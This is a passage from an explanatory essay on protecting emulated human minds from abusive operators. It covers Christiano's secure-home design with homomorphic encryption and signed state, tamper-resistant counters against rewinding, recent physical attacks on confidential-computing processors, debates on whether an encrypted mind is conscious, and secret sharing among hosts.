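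(*S*[*t*+1], *output*[*t*]) = *C*(*S*[*t*], *input*[*t*])

Christiano wraps this circuit in an obfuscated controller that contains a secret key. Between steps the host stores only an encrypted and signed state, *S′*[*t*]. To advance the mind, it gives the controller that state and the next input. The controller then does five things:

1. It checks the signature on *S′*[*t*] and refuses to go on if the signature is wrong.
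2. It decrypts *S′*[*t*] to get *S*[*t*].
3. It runs *C* on *S*[*t*] and the input, which gives the next state and an output.
4. It encrypts and signs the next state to make *S′*[*t*+1].
5. It hands *S′*[*t*+1] and the readable output to the host.

The decrypted state exists only within the scrambled calculation, where an operator who watches every wire still can't make sense of it.

If the operator changes a single bit of the stored state, hoping to make the occupant more obedient, the signature no longer matches, because it depends on the entire state. The controller then stops at the first check. He would need the secret key to produce a new signature. Homomorphic encryption alone would not have stopped him, since his 4,751 was a valid encrypted bit.

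| Operator's power | With homomorphic encryption alone | With a secure home |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the state | Only the key holder can | Blocked |
| Editing | Works, though he can't see the result | The controller rejects the altered state |
| Controlling the senses | He can feed false signals straight to the mind | He can lie to the home or send it nothing |
| Copying and rewinding | Still possible | Still possible |
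| Pausing, slowing and deleting | Still possible | Still possible |

The operator can still copy or rewind the mind, because an old state carries a genuine signature, and preventing this requires additional mechanisms. Christiano leaves the proof that the controller works as an easy exercise for the reader, joking that these are dangerous last words in cryptography. Without that proof, the scheme is not a good enough reason for anyone to have themselves scanned.

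### The price

Homomorphic encryption makes data much larger. In a scheme meant as a teaching example, Gentry suggests noise of λ bits, a key of λ² bits and a random multiplier of λ⁵ bits for a security level of λ. If λ is 100, one encrypted bit takes up about ten billion bits, or more than a gigabyte. Later schemes are far more compact, but *Representation biases* (2025), a paper about what one can learn from the internal representations of brains and neural networks, still describes homomorphic computing as generally too slow for many practical uses.

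Encryption also rules out some shortcuts. Gentry points out that a host searching encrypted files must process all of them, since skipping half would reveal that the answer wasn't there. Similarly, few neurons in a brain fire in any given millisecond, so an ordinary simulator saves effort by updating only the connections of those that did, but a host that can't see which neurons fired has to update every connection at every step. Gentry notes that revealing some information can speed up the search. If you disclose that your files are in a certain 1% of the data, the search takes a hundredth of the work. For an emulated mind, the equivalent would be disclosing which neurons are active, which is close to what the encryption was meant to hide.

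In 2021, Christiano guessed that obfuscating an entire person and home would slow them down by a factor more like 10^10 than 10, and that research would probably never make this fast enough. He therefore suggested using homomorphic encryption for most of the brain simulation and obfuscating only a small controller that checks and decrypts the results. He guessed that the slowdown from homomorphic encryption would eventually settle at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

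The controller also has to verify that the host did the calculation correctly, but it doesn't have the computing power to repeat the work. Cryptographic methods let the host supply a proof that takes much less time to check than the calculation itself takes. Christiano could imagine the overhead of such proofs getting closer to a factor of 2 than of 100. He hoped the overhead could be reduced further because brain simulation is so repetitive, and because the host can safely know that it is simulating a brain as long as it can't see the brain's state. He wouldn't have been surprised by a total overhead of a factor of 2, but he also thought 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

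The table applies these factors to a brain model that needs 10^18 operations a second, the speed that defines an exascale supercomputer. The last column assumes that the protected mind runs on a machine just fast enough to run it unprotected at human speed.

| Slowdown | Operations a second needed for human speed | Time outside while the mind lives one day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^18 | 1 day |
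| 2 | 2 × 10^18 | 2 days |
| 100 | 10^20 | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 10^21 | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 10^22 | 27 years |
| 10^10 | 10^28 | 27 million years |

The field report's estimate of about 10^19 operations a second would make every figure in the middle column ten times larger. On either estimate, obfuscating the whole mind is hopeless because a single second of experience would take over 300 years. If the slowdown were 100 to 1,000, a rich and patient person might accept it, much as some people now pay to have themselves frozen. With a slowdown of 2, protection would take about as much extra computing as running a second copy.

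At the wages Hanson forecasts, a worker who earned $1.10 for every dollar of hardware could not afford even a twofold slowdown, and the best paid, who earned $4, could not afford a tenfold one. Christiano expects that some digital people will eventually be able to afford the encryption but most will never have it, and he hopes the rest will be safe for other reasons. Those without it would include the mass-copied workers of "Lena", who need it most.

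### Getting past the walls

The cryptography may fail if someone finds a fast solution to a problem that everyone thought was hard, if someone builds far bigger computers, or if the programmers make a mistake. A thief could store the encrypted file for fifty years and open it once the encryption can be broken, so the scheme has to withstand every advance made while any copy survives.

The home's own software is an easier target. An attacker can send it trillions of malicious messages to find one that makes it leak its contents. Because he can rewind the home after each attempt, it can't detect that it is under attack. Christiano says that with present software engineering this would be fatal unless the home were extremely simple, though he thinks that in the long run writing a secure home will be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. Keeping the home simple would mean limiting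 comforts, such as a way to show visitors' faces or explore somebody else's world, because each one adds code that has to handle messages from strangers.

An attacker might also persuade an occupant who can read their own code to send it to someone. Christiano's ideal home gives its occupant as much control as possible over their own mental state, but he suggests that he might deny himself the ability to inspect his code, or restrict himself in other ways. I think most people should accept that restriction, since even a careful person has bad days and an attacker who can rewind the emulation needs only one of them. But it means giving up some of the self-knowledge and freedom that make emulation attractive.

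Encryption doesn't protect what the occupant chooses to say. An attacker could train a model on years of the occupant's conversation to predict their responses. By the time emulated minds exist, such models may have learned so much about people in general that they need very little data from any one person. The model wouldn't contain a secret that the occupant had never hinted at, but the attacker could still use it to rehearse thousands of approaches before trying one on the occupant. The occupant could pass every message through software that strips out personal style, or talk only to people who promise not to keep records, but it would be hard to stay close to anyone that way.

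### Alone in the house

Some readers of Christiano's proposal objected that being forced to retreat into your home is solitary confinement. The operator controls the connection to the outside world, so an occupant who refuses the operator's messages has nobody else to talk to.

Christiano replied that two people can each stay in their own home and have a call that feels like sitting in the same room. Each home would display the other person and transmit touch. With a secret key kept in each home, they could also confirm who was calling and prevent an operator in the middle from listening in or impersonating either of them. This covers ordinary life, but Christiano accepts that a captive wouldn't get to call their friends, though in their home they would still be free to occupy themselves or pause.

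Letting a friend move in doesn't solve the problem, because the friend would also want protection from the host's household. That would mean putting one secure home inside another, and if each layer slows its contents by a factor of 100, the friend would run 10,000 times slower. Christiano instead proposes putting two homes near each other and connecting them. A captive can't arrange that, and has no reason to trust any copy of a friend that the captor provides.

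Pausing makes this confinement less cruel than human imprisonment, because a prisoner in a cell has to live through every hour. The occupant could set the home to stay paused until it received a message signed by someone they trusted, and would not experience the wait. But a paused mind depends on the host to keep its file and deliver the message.

Christiano's larger hope is that an abuser who can't hurt the occupant or force them to work will see no point in running them. His critics pointed out that the abuser would then have no reason to keep them either. For a mind held by a slaver, a secure home replaces the prospect of endless abuse with a risk of abandonment. Most people would probably prefer that risk, but a secure home does not protect the mind's availability.

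### Whether an encrypted mind would feel anything

If encrypting a mind ended its experience, the encryption would protect a program that talked like that mind but felt nothing. An employer could also exploit this possibility by encrypting his emulated workers and claiming that they could not suffer.

Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, credits his former student Andy Drucker with a thought experiment about whether a computer running an encrypted simulation of your brain would produce your consciousness. Suppose someone homomorphically encrypts the simulation and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone near the computer, the data it processes would look like gibberish.

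Jessica Taylor, who writes about decision theory and the philosophy of mind, argued on 22 October 2025 that it probably is, even if somebody destroys the key. Writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, she starts from the assumption that an ordinary emulation can be conscious and proceeds in three steps:

1. Encrypt the emulation but leave the key beside the computer. The encryption then hides nothing in practice and is just one more layer of software. Decrypting the results gives exactly what the conscious emulation would have produced, perhaps including a record of every state it passed through. It would be odd to get all this from a process in which nobody experienced anything.
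2. Move the key a centimetre away. This shouldn't affect the experience, and neither should the next centimetre, so the key can end up a light year away.
3. Destroy the distant key. If experience stopped at that moment, it would depend on a remote event that made no difference to the computer. And if somebody later guessed the key, it would be strange for the experience to come back.

Arguments by small steps deserve suspicion because small changes can add up, as when removing one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap of sand. But moving the key changes nothing in the computer, so the second and third steps look fairly strong. The first step is the best one to challenge, because getting the same results doesn't prove that the same experience occurred. An astronomically large table listing your brain's response to every possible series of stimuli would also give the same results, and many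 people doubt that looking up answers in it would feel like anything.

Homomorphic encryption preserves much more than a table would. As *Representation biases* explains, each step of the encrypted calculation produces something that decrypts to the corresponding step of the original, so the causal order is preserved. But the form of the states changes, and Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, offer a reason why that might matter. They argue that if consciousness is a matter of computation, the states involved must be the system's own. Each must be a real distinction that affects how the system behaves when disturbed, rather than a grouping that exists only in an observer's code.

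One can use this test against Taylor. A vast number of different ciphertexts all stand for "this neuron is firing", and only the key shows what they have in common. Disturbing the memory at random usually produces garbage, whereas disturbing a brain would produce a slightly different thought. Once the key is gone, no readable behaviour depends on which neuron fired.

But the key fixed the grouping before the calculation began, so an observer didn't make it up afterwards, and it holds for every input the mind might have received. The right kind of disturbance also has the right effect, as when adding 1 to 4,750 flipped the bit. The grouping is hard to find, but it exists. I think an encrypted mind with a working key passes the test, while one whose key no longer exists is a harder case.

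Wegloop and Vach raise a more radical objection in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020). They use a simplified scheme in which one set of encrypted numbers has two meanings. With the keys 3 and 5, the number 10 decrypts to 1 under the first key and 0 under the second, because it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and none when divided by 5. The number 6 decrypts to 0 and 1, 15 to 0 under both keys, and 16 to 1 under both. These four numbers are enough to encode any two messages of equal length in a single ciphertext. A computer could then run one calculation that decrypts under one key to a person answering a question about her name, and under the other to the same person watching a cat play with yarn. They argue that one calculation can't be both experiences, so running a simulation can't be what determines an experience.

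The natural reply is that there are two experiences. A number's remainders on division by 3 and by 5 are independent pieces of information, and adding or multiplying numbers acts on each remainder separately, so the computer is doing two calculations side by side, much as it could run two programs. Wegloop and Vach reject a reply of this sort because it would imply that minds are everywhere, since with a clever enough code one could read a simulated person into a shaken box of sand. But that code would fit only the one shake that happened. One couldn't use it to work out what the sand would have done if somebody had asked the person a different question. Kanai and Ma require a real computation to get such cases right, and the two-key calculation meets that requirement. Wegloop and Vach also say that their scheme isn't necessarily secure. A realistic scheme has so few possible keys compared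 with possible brain states that a wrong key would almost certainly give noise and not a second person.

Aaronson explores another possible answer, though he says he doesn't know whether it is correct. Perhaps a conscious system must constantly amplify microscopic events into permanent large-scale records, in a way that prevents anyone from making an exact working copy of it. Homomorphic encryption may then fail to hide a conscious brain, because those microscopic events happen outside the encryption. But an ordinary emulation is copyable software, so on this view it wouldn't be conscious, with or without encryption. This contradicts this discussion's assumption that an emulation can be conscious, and gives no reason to think that encryption would make one less conscious.

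Taylor also argues that if a mind without a key has experiences, someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe still couldn't work out what they were in any feasible time. She thinks this means that the mind goes beyond reality or that reality goes beyond physics, and admits that she doesn't know what to make of it. J Bostock, a commenter on her essay, sees no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents easy to compute. He seems right to me, since physics can determine a fact that nobody has time to calculate. Taylor's argument about experience doesn't depend on her conclusion about physics and reality.

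The secure home needs only the first step of Taylor's argument, because its key still exists, locked in the controller, and its occupant can still answer when a friend calls. A harder case would arise if every copy of the controller were lost while the host kept running the homomorphically encrypted part. Taylor's argument implies that the occupant might still be conscious but unable to reach anyone. The host would see only meaningless numbers and could not know whether switching off the machine would kill someone.

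## Preventing unauthorised copies and rewinding

Christiano's secure home makes every run of the mind follow the home's rules, but it doesn't limit the number of runs. An operator can still save an encrypted state and go back to it later, which *Secure homes for digital people* says is impossible to prevent on ordinary computers.

Anyone who holds an encrypted file can copy it. If the operator runs a copy of the mind, it can't detect this from inside. It could look up the date, roll dice, or ask a friend whether they had already talked today, but the results would all arrive through the operator's machine, and he could play back the ones he recorded during the first run. *On the Security of Practical and Complete Homomorphic Encrypted Computation* (Breuer and Bowen, 2016) treats the operator as the adversary and offers proofs that he can neither decipher a user's data nor alter a program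 to get a result he intends. Neither guarantee would prevent him from running the same program repeatedly.

Christiano aims for a single timeline, meaning that nobody can copy the mind or return it to an earlier state without its permission. The mind could still authorise a particular copy, though it couldn't force anyone to run that copy. Enforcing a single timeline requires something outside the program that changes whenever the mind takes in something new, and that the operator can't copy or rewind.

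### A chip that counts

The simplest candidate is a small tamper-resistant chip. It contains a secret signing key and a counter, *k*, and works with the obfuscated controller that advances the mind:

1. The operator gives the chip the next input, *x*.
2. The chip signs the pair (*x*, *k*) and adds 1 to its counter.
3. The controller checks the signature and checks that *k* matches the mind's own step number. If either check fails, the mind doesn't advance.

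Suppose an interrogator tries a threat at step 41. The chip signs the threat with the number 41 and moves on to 42. The threat fails, so he restores the snapshot from step 41 and prepares a bribe. The restored mind will accept only an input signed with 41, and the chip will never sign with 41 again, so he gets one attempt instead of 5,000.

The operator still has the signature on the threat, so he can send the same threat to the same snapshot as often as he likes. The mind will respond as it did before, so he will learn nothing new. But on the view Bostrom calls Duplication, each repetition of a painful hour is another painful hour. An operator who had recorded one terrible day could run it a thousand times without a new signature, so a single timeline protects the mind less well against cruelty than against manipulation.

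To authorise a copy, the mind needs the public key of a second chip, which will sign the copy's inputs. It also needs to know that the key belongs to a real chip, because an operator could generate a key on a laptop and claim that it came from a chip. Christiano suggests that the manufacturer sign the public key of every chip it makes and that the mind remember the manufacturer's public key. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could use it to certify keys that didn't come from a chip.

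A trusted person elsewhere could do the chip's job, if the mind could wait for a message to travel there and back whenever it received a new input. A delay of a tenth of a second is tolerable at human speed, but a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience it as 100 seconds. Two such minds talking on neighbouring machines would wait that long for each remark.

### A hundred devices with two secrets each

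Christiano thinks a more limited device might be easier to build than a general trusted chip. It holds two secrets and will reveal either one on request, but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number *n*, and the device's secrets are the manufacturer's signatures on (*n*, 0) and (*n*, 1). The mind starts with a list of 100 such devices. To advance it:

1. The operator offers an input, together with the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step.
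2. The home puts both through a hash function, which turns any message into a random-looking string of fixed length, and outputs the resulting 100 bits.
3. The operator asks each device on the current list for one secret. If the first bit is 0, he asks the first device for its 0 secret, and so on down the list.
4. The home checks all 100 signatures. Only then does it pass the input to the mind and adopt the new list.

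Suppose the threat produces a string that begins 0110 and the bribe produces one that begins 0011. The operator sends the threat first, so the first four devices release their secrets for 0, 1, 1 and 0. When he restores the snapshot and tries the bribe, he already has the secrets he needs from the first and third devices. He also needs the 0 secret from the second and the 1 secret from the fourth, but those devices have each released their other secret and can't release a second. Two random 100-bit strings differ in about 50 places, and a single difference is enough to stop him.

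The string has to depend on the new serial numbers as well as the input. Otherwise the operator could run the same input twice with two different lists of new devices, and from the next step on he would have two separate minds, each with a full set of devices.

The weak point is the length of the string. The operator can cheat if he finds a threat and a bribe that produce the same 100 bits, because one set of signatures is then valid for both. Any given pair matches with probability 1 in 2^100, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages, so he can expect a match after roughly 2^50 messages, about 10^15. He can easily produce that many by varying a text in fifty places, with two possible wordings at each. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second would need two or three weeks to hash them.

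One match gives him only two attempts, but he can repeat the trick. If the string depends only on the input and the serial numbers, and both branches use the same new devices, one more match splits both branches. Thirteen successive matches produce 2^13, or 8,192, different histories, and the same computer could find those matches within a year. A 256-bit string would make a single match take about 2^128 tries, which is infeasible, but each step would then use up 256 devices.

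The home could instead mix a secret key into the hash, so that the operator couldn't calculate the strings himself. He could still get them from the home, which outputs the string before it needs any signatures, and restore the home after each try. But every try would require a run of the slow obfuscated controller. At one run a second, 2^50 tries would take 36 million years of computer time. If engineers cut each run to a thousandth of a second, a million computers could finish in about two weeks. With a keyed hash, 100 devices are therefore enough only while the controller stays slow or expensive. Since the secure home won't be practical unless the controller becomes fast and cheap, using 256 devices looks safer.

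A mind that took in something new every second would use up 22 million devices a day. Either each chip would have to hold a huge number of independent pairs of secrets, or the mind would have to receive input from the outside world in batches. Whoever had the manufacturer's signing key could also produce both secrets of every device, so the scheme still depends on one company's honesty.

### A secret that nobody can copy

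Quantum physics might remove the need to trust a manufacturer. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally changes it. Christiano proposes replacing the trusted chip with a small quantum computer that belongs to the operator and that the mind doesn't trust at all. In outline:

1. The controller chooses 100 mathematical functions that are hard to reverse. Each gives the same output for two different inputs.
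2. For each function, the quantum computer prepares a superposition of the two inputs, a state that contains both although a measurement yields only one.
3. The quantum computer proves to the controller that it has both, using an operation that doesn't reveal either. Anyone who measures the state to read a value gets one input and loses the other, and working out the missing one is infeasible.
4. Before advancing the mind, the controller sends encrypted instructions that turn the old state into a new one. It then asks for measurements that prove the quantum computer has followed them and can't undo them.

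To rewind the mind, an operator would need its old quantum state. But advancing the mind destroys that state, and the operator couldn't have kept a copy.

The last step is unfinished. Christiano borrows it from existing methods for checking the work of an untrusted quantum computer, and says an expert would need to spend some time on it. He gives the idea at least 85% odds of working, but considers it much sketchier than his other designs. He had worked on a related problem with Urmila Mahadev, whose papers he draws on, so his guess is informed. That still leaves up to a 15% chance that the idea fails before anyone tries to build it, which is high for a protection that someone's life would depend on.

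If it works, authorised copying becomes easier. The controller would have the quantum computer expand its 100 secrets to 400, use up 200 to check the result, and give 100 to each of the two minds, without more trusted hardware. But somebody would have to consult a quantum computer for every new input, either on site or remotely, with a delay.

The protection also fails against anyone who can run the entire home in superposition, because he could undo the whole process. Christiano expects that quantum computers with quadrillions of quantum bits will eventually exist. (The field report's memory estimate for a human emulation comes to between 8 and 24 quadrillion ordinary bits.) An attacker with such a machine and the current quantum secret could make many copies of the mind. But he couldn't revive older snapshots if the mind's old secrets had been regularly destroyed and replaced.

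### A public record

A commenter on Christiano's proposal suggested using a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain and that is hard to forge. The mind would refuse to run without access to this record. At regular intervals it would post its name, a hash of its current state and a pointer to its previous post, then wait until others had added many more blocks. If it saw too many posts from itself, it would stop. Copies could also leave each other encrypted messages, so a mind might allow more copies if existing ones reported good treatment.

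These posts can limit abuse but can't prevent it. Identical copies make identical posts, so the mind can count only copies whose experiences have diverged. The operator could also show the mind an old version of the record with forged blocks added. Each history would contain a different post and need its own forged blocks, so 5,000 attempts would take 5,000 times as much forgery as one. That might deter a petty criminal but is unlikely to deter a state. The operator could also rerun whatever happened between two posts without forging anything. If the mind posted once an hour, he could try every approach that takes less than an hour.

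### Chips on sale today

The counting chip and the two-secret devices have to keep secrets from the person who holds the hardware. The nearest commercial product is confidential computing, a feature of Intel and AMD server processors. Cloud companies use it to assure customers that even cloud staff can't read their data.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. A small security processor inside the chip makes a separate key for each virtual machine, a customer's self-contained computer on a shared server. The chip encrypts whatever that machine writes to memory, so the host's software can read only scrambled data. For attestation, the security processor calculates a hash of the program as it loads and signs it with a key derived from fuses set in the chip at the factory. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the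 hash with the hash of the program she expected.

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is any good. The program it identifies may have a back door. An attestation also can't stop the host from ending the program at any time. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers under Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation to an internet connection. None stopped an attacker from letting a customer verify a genuine server and then diverting her data to a compromised one. A woman who used attestation to check on her emulated father could end up talking to an impostor, unless the two of them shared a key of their own.

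Attestation can help with Witham's second problem, how a mind can know that the operator is locked out, only if the mind is already protected from editing. The mind could send the chip a random number, get it back signed together with the hash of the program the mind is running in, and check the signature against the maker's public key. But an operator who can edit the mind can change the public key it remembers, or give it a false memory of having checked. Attestation is more useful to people outside and to someone who inspects the machine before being scanned.

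AMD's guarantees also leave out physical attacks. Asad and colleagues say that AMD's design treats the host's software as hostile but trusts whoever physically has the machine not to tamper with it, although the same company usually controls both. A bank that rents a server may find this acceptable, but an emulated mind needs protection from whoever has the machine.

### Four attacks in a year

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers disclosed four physical attacks on these processors, all using a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory.

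| Attack | Disclosed | What the researchers broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Memory protection on Intel and AMD servers with older (DDR4) memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Attestation on Intel SGX, also with DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Encryption and attestation keys on Intel and AMD servers with current (DDR5) memory | Under $1,000 |
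| DDRop | September 2026 | Protection against outdated data on current Intel and AMD servers, and attestation on Intel TDX | $159 in parts |

Someone with access to a server's motherboard could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. WireTap, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue, uses parts that are readily available second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test version of a privacy network, which then sent them its secret seed.

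Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a valid report about a protected machine that doesn't exist. An emulated mind's family could check the report every day and find nothing wrong while the mind ran on an unprotected computer. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack extracted such keys from fully updated machines. The stolen keys can also help compromise the equivalent protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, according to SecurityWeek.

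DDRop is the attack most relevant to rewinding. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the memory encryption on these servers lacks freshness, an assurance that the data are the latest version, so old encrypted data still decrypt perfectly. The team's device makes the processor keep reading an old value as if it were new, which amounts to rewinding one small piece of memory. On Intel TDX, the team could also make a machine with a back door pass attestation as a trusted one. According to *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026), the team claims that this is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, while earlier ones only read data.

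AMD and Intel have consistently replied that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail for that reason. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its out-of-scope statement. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that no simple software patch is feasible.

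AMD repairs weaknesses that a host can exploit through software, but it leaves customers to deal with an operator who attacks the hardware with a circuit board. It issued updates for StackWarp, which let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected machine, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). It also issued firmware updates for Fabricked, which let a host read protected memory and forge attestations without touching the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

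### Counters that run backwards

Ordinary computers already have rising counters like the one in Christiano's chip, and *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) tested them. By default, a Windows computer allows 32 wrong guesses at a PIN and then one more every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes 69 days. Many computers keep the record of wrong guesses on a flash chip outside the processor. On newer models, a counter in that chip is meant to stop anyone from restoring an older record.

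The team bypassed the counters on two laptops and could then erase the record of failed guesses, just as an interrogator would erase an emulated mind's memory of failed attempts. Finding a four-digit PIN took at most 40 hours. For the six-digit PIN that can protect an encrypted disk, the attack cut the longest possible search from 19 years to 20 days. Werling and colleagues informed seven organisations, including Intel, AMD and Microsoft. None committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft raised the minimum PIN length it recommends to six digits.

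This poor record doesn't show that a reliable counting chip is impossible. The attacks on servers work because a server's memory is too large to fit inside the processor, so data must travel along wires the operator can reach. A counting chip needs to store only a key and a number, both of which fit inside it. Freshness is also easier to provide on a small scale. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an older consumer version of Intel SGX resisted this type of attack because its encryption varied with every write. The PC counters failed because of flaws in particular products, which a careful designer might avoid.

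The operator of an emulated mind may have decades to work on one chip, and he needs to succeed only once. Asad and colleagues list opening the chip and disturbing its power supply among the attacks that can defeat such hardware. If he extracted the signing key, he could sign any input with any number and rewind the mind as often as he liked. The obfuscated controller would still stop him from reading or editing the mind, because that protection doesn't rely on the chip.

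Several recent proposals try to establish who physically controls a machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that an ordinary attestation gives no evidence that the machine is somewhere safe from physical attack, so it adds a second signed statement from the cloud company. Intel has published a format for similar statements, though the Ritual engineer says the tools for using it haven't shipped. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party hold the machine whenever someone with a reason to cheat would otherwise have access to it.

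Such statements help against burglars and against small operators who pretend to be large ones. They identify the operator but don't restrain him, so a mind that fears its cloud company gains nothing from that company's signature. The advice about neutral parties is more useful. A counting chip signs only short messages, so it doesn't have to sit beside the computers that run the mind. If an independent party kept it in another building, the operator couldn't tamper with it alone. The mind would then have to wait for messages to travel to the chip and back, and trust whoever kept the chip.

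### Backups that won't run

A protection that stops an operator from restoring an old snapshot also stops a rescuer from doing so. Suppose a fire destroys an emulated mind at step 1,000,000 and a friend has a backup from step 900,000. The backup needs an input signed with the number 900,000, but the chip that signs inputs is already past that number and can't go back. If the fire destroyed the chip too, even a perfect copy from the moment before the fire could never receive new input.

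Commenters on Christiano's proposal found a partial way round this. The friend could give the backup the same signed inputs the original had received since step 900,000, until it caught up. This works only if someone has kept a complete log. An honest host could send the log to the mind's friends while the mind was running, but a hostile host could withhold it, because he controls the connection. Catching up also means living through the missing period again. If Duplication is right, restoring someone after a miserable year would put them through a second miserable year, although they would remember only one.

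The mind could instead let a group of trustees declare it lost and authorise a restart from the backup. It would lose everything since the backup, which might be a day or ten years old. The trustees would also have the power to create a second copy, so an operator could bribe them or fake a fire, and they would have no sure way to check that the original had been destroyed. A planned move to another host is easier, because the old chip could name its successor in a final signed message and then erase its key.

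The trustees could reduce the damage by allowing at most one restart a year. An interrogator who deceived them every time would then get one extra attempt a year instead of thousands a day. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, he would need centuries to have an even chance of succeeding. The limit would offer much less protection against someone who wanted a single copy to torment or put to work.

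Spare chips also help. If a mind accepted an input signed by any four of its five chips, it could keep running after losing one. An operator who wanted to give it two different inputs at the same step would need eight signatures. Each uncompromised chip would sign only one of the inputs, so he would have to compromise three chips. Requiring all five signatures would force him to compromise all five, but then the mind could not continue if any one of them failed.

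No backup policy is right for every emulated mind. A mind with an honest host and unreliable power should want backups that are easy to run, while one held by a slaver should want none. The mind has to choose before it knows which kind of host it will have.

### Snapshots from before the protection

Christiano notes that a mind could start without a single timeline and add one later, when it found hardware it trusted. But the new rule would apply only to later versions. An earlier snapshot doesn't include the instruction to check for signatures, so it will run for anybody who can start it. With the quantum design, someone who held an earlier copy could make many more from it and set up a separate quantum secret for each. Christiano adds that extra work would be needed to stop such a copy from also breaking the current mind's protection, and he isn't certain that this is possible.

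Old snapshots become less useful to a spy as passwords change and plans go out of date. But a sadist or an employer of unpaid copies could still use them, because a copy of the person from ten years ago can suffer and work as well as a current one. The earliest snapshot is the scan itself. To keep it from being exposed, the scanner would have to encrypt its data as it read the brain and never store a readable version, and the person would have to verify this before the scan.

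## Keeping the mind running and dividing control among hosts

An emulated mind that nobody can read, edit, copy or rewind still needs someone to run it. A computer has to calculate its next state perhaps a thousand times for every second of experience, and somebody has to pay for the electricity. Cryptography can't force anyone to keep the computer running or to pay for it. Under the scheme in *Secure homes for digital people*, the operator could still kill the occupant "prematurely", even if the encryption worked perfectly. Availability, the assurance that somebody will go on running the mind, depends on finding people with both the means and a reason to run it.

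### Refusing to run

Christiano's virtual home requests the memory and computing it needs from its host. If the host doesn't supply them, the home can pause until they arrive or respond in some other way. A mind could set conditions about its treatment in the same way, and stay paused whenever it found that the host had broken them.

Christiano's critics pointed out that a captor who can't profit from such a mind has no reason to keep it. One commenter concluded that the scheme helps only against someone who would readily enslave a mind but hesitate to delete it painlessly, and doubted that many such people existed. Another replied that a captor who expected to gain nothing wouldn't take the mind in the first place. The first commenter conceded that the scheme would ruin a "cheap hosting" business that secretly made its money by forcing its customers to work, but still worried about deletion.

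Each of them is right about a different moment, before or after the theft. Suppose stealing a mind costs a criminal $100,000 and its forced labour would bring in $1 million. If the mind's refusal leaves him only a 5% chance of getting any work out of it, the theft returns $50,000 on average, which is less than it costs. But once he has the mind, the $100,000 is already spent. He then compares the cost of the disks with whatever he might still gain, perhaps from a ransom or from breaking the encryption in twenty years, and wipes them if the gain is too small.

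Refusal therefore deters only people who know about it in advance, which is why shops put up signs saying the staff can't open the safe. It works best against thieves, because a thief usually takes a copy, and if he deletes it for refusing to run, the original carries on elsewhere. But a captor who is the mind's only host can kill it by deleting it.

The mind has some bargaining power over a sole host who lives off its labour, because the host loses income if it stops work. How much depends on how hard the mind is to replace, and in Hanson's economy of copied workers the host could run a more willing mind on the same hardware the same day. The host might also threaten to delete the mind unless it works. A mind that wants to live may give in, and a host who can rewind it can keep trying from different moments until it does. To guard against this, the mind could fix the home's conditions in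 advance so that even it could not change them under threat.

Rigid conditions are dangerous with an honest host, though. A home that requires a signed message from a particular friend every day will stop for good when the friend dies. One that requires full speed will stop during a power shortage that it could have survived by slowing down. It would be safer for the home to slow down or pause during a shortage and refuse to run only when there are signs of abuse, but a dishonest host can make abuse look like a shortage.

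Refusal is useless against someone who wants the mind gone, such as an heir waiting for its money or a company whose crimes it witnessed. It also doesn't help if the host doesn't care. The first commenter suggested an outside agency that would punish hosts who couldn't show that they still held an up-to-date state of everyone in their charge. That would give a host a reason to keep a mind that did no work for it. The mind could also make sure no single host could delete it.

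### Splitting a mind into shares

Leaving snapshots with several hosts helps a mind survive the loss of one, but any of those hosts could then abuse it. Copy protection may also stop the spare snapshots from running. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, removes much of the conflict between survival and protection from abuse. It splits a secret among *n* hosts so that any *t* of them can recover it, while fewer than *t* learn nothing about it.

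Take five hosts and a threshold of three, and let the secret be the number 42. In Shamir's method, the person splitting it picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and uses them to define a curve:

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*²

The arithmetic wraps round at 101, as hours do at 12 on a clock. Host 1 receives *f*(1), which is 64, and hosts 2 to 5 receive 96, 37, 89 and 50. The secret is the curve's value at zero, which nobody receives.

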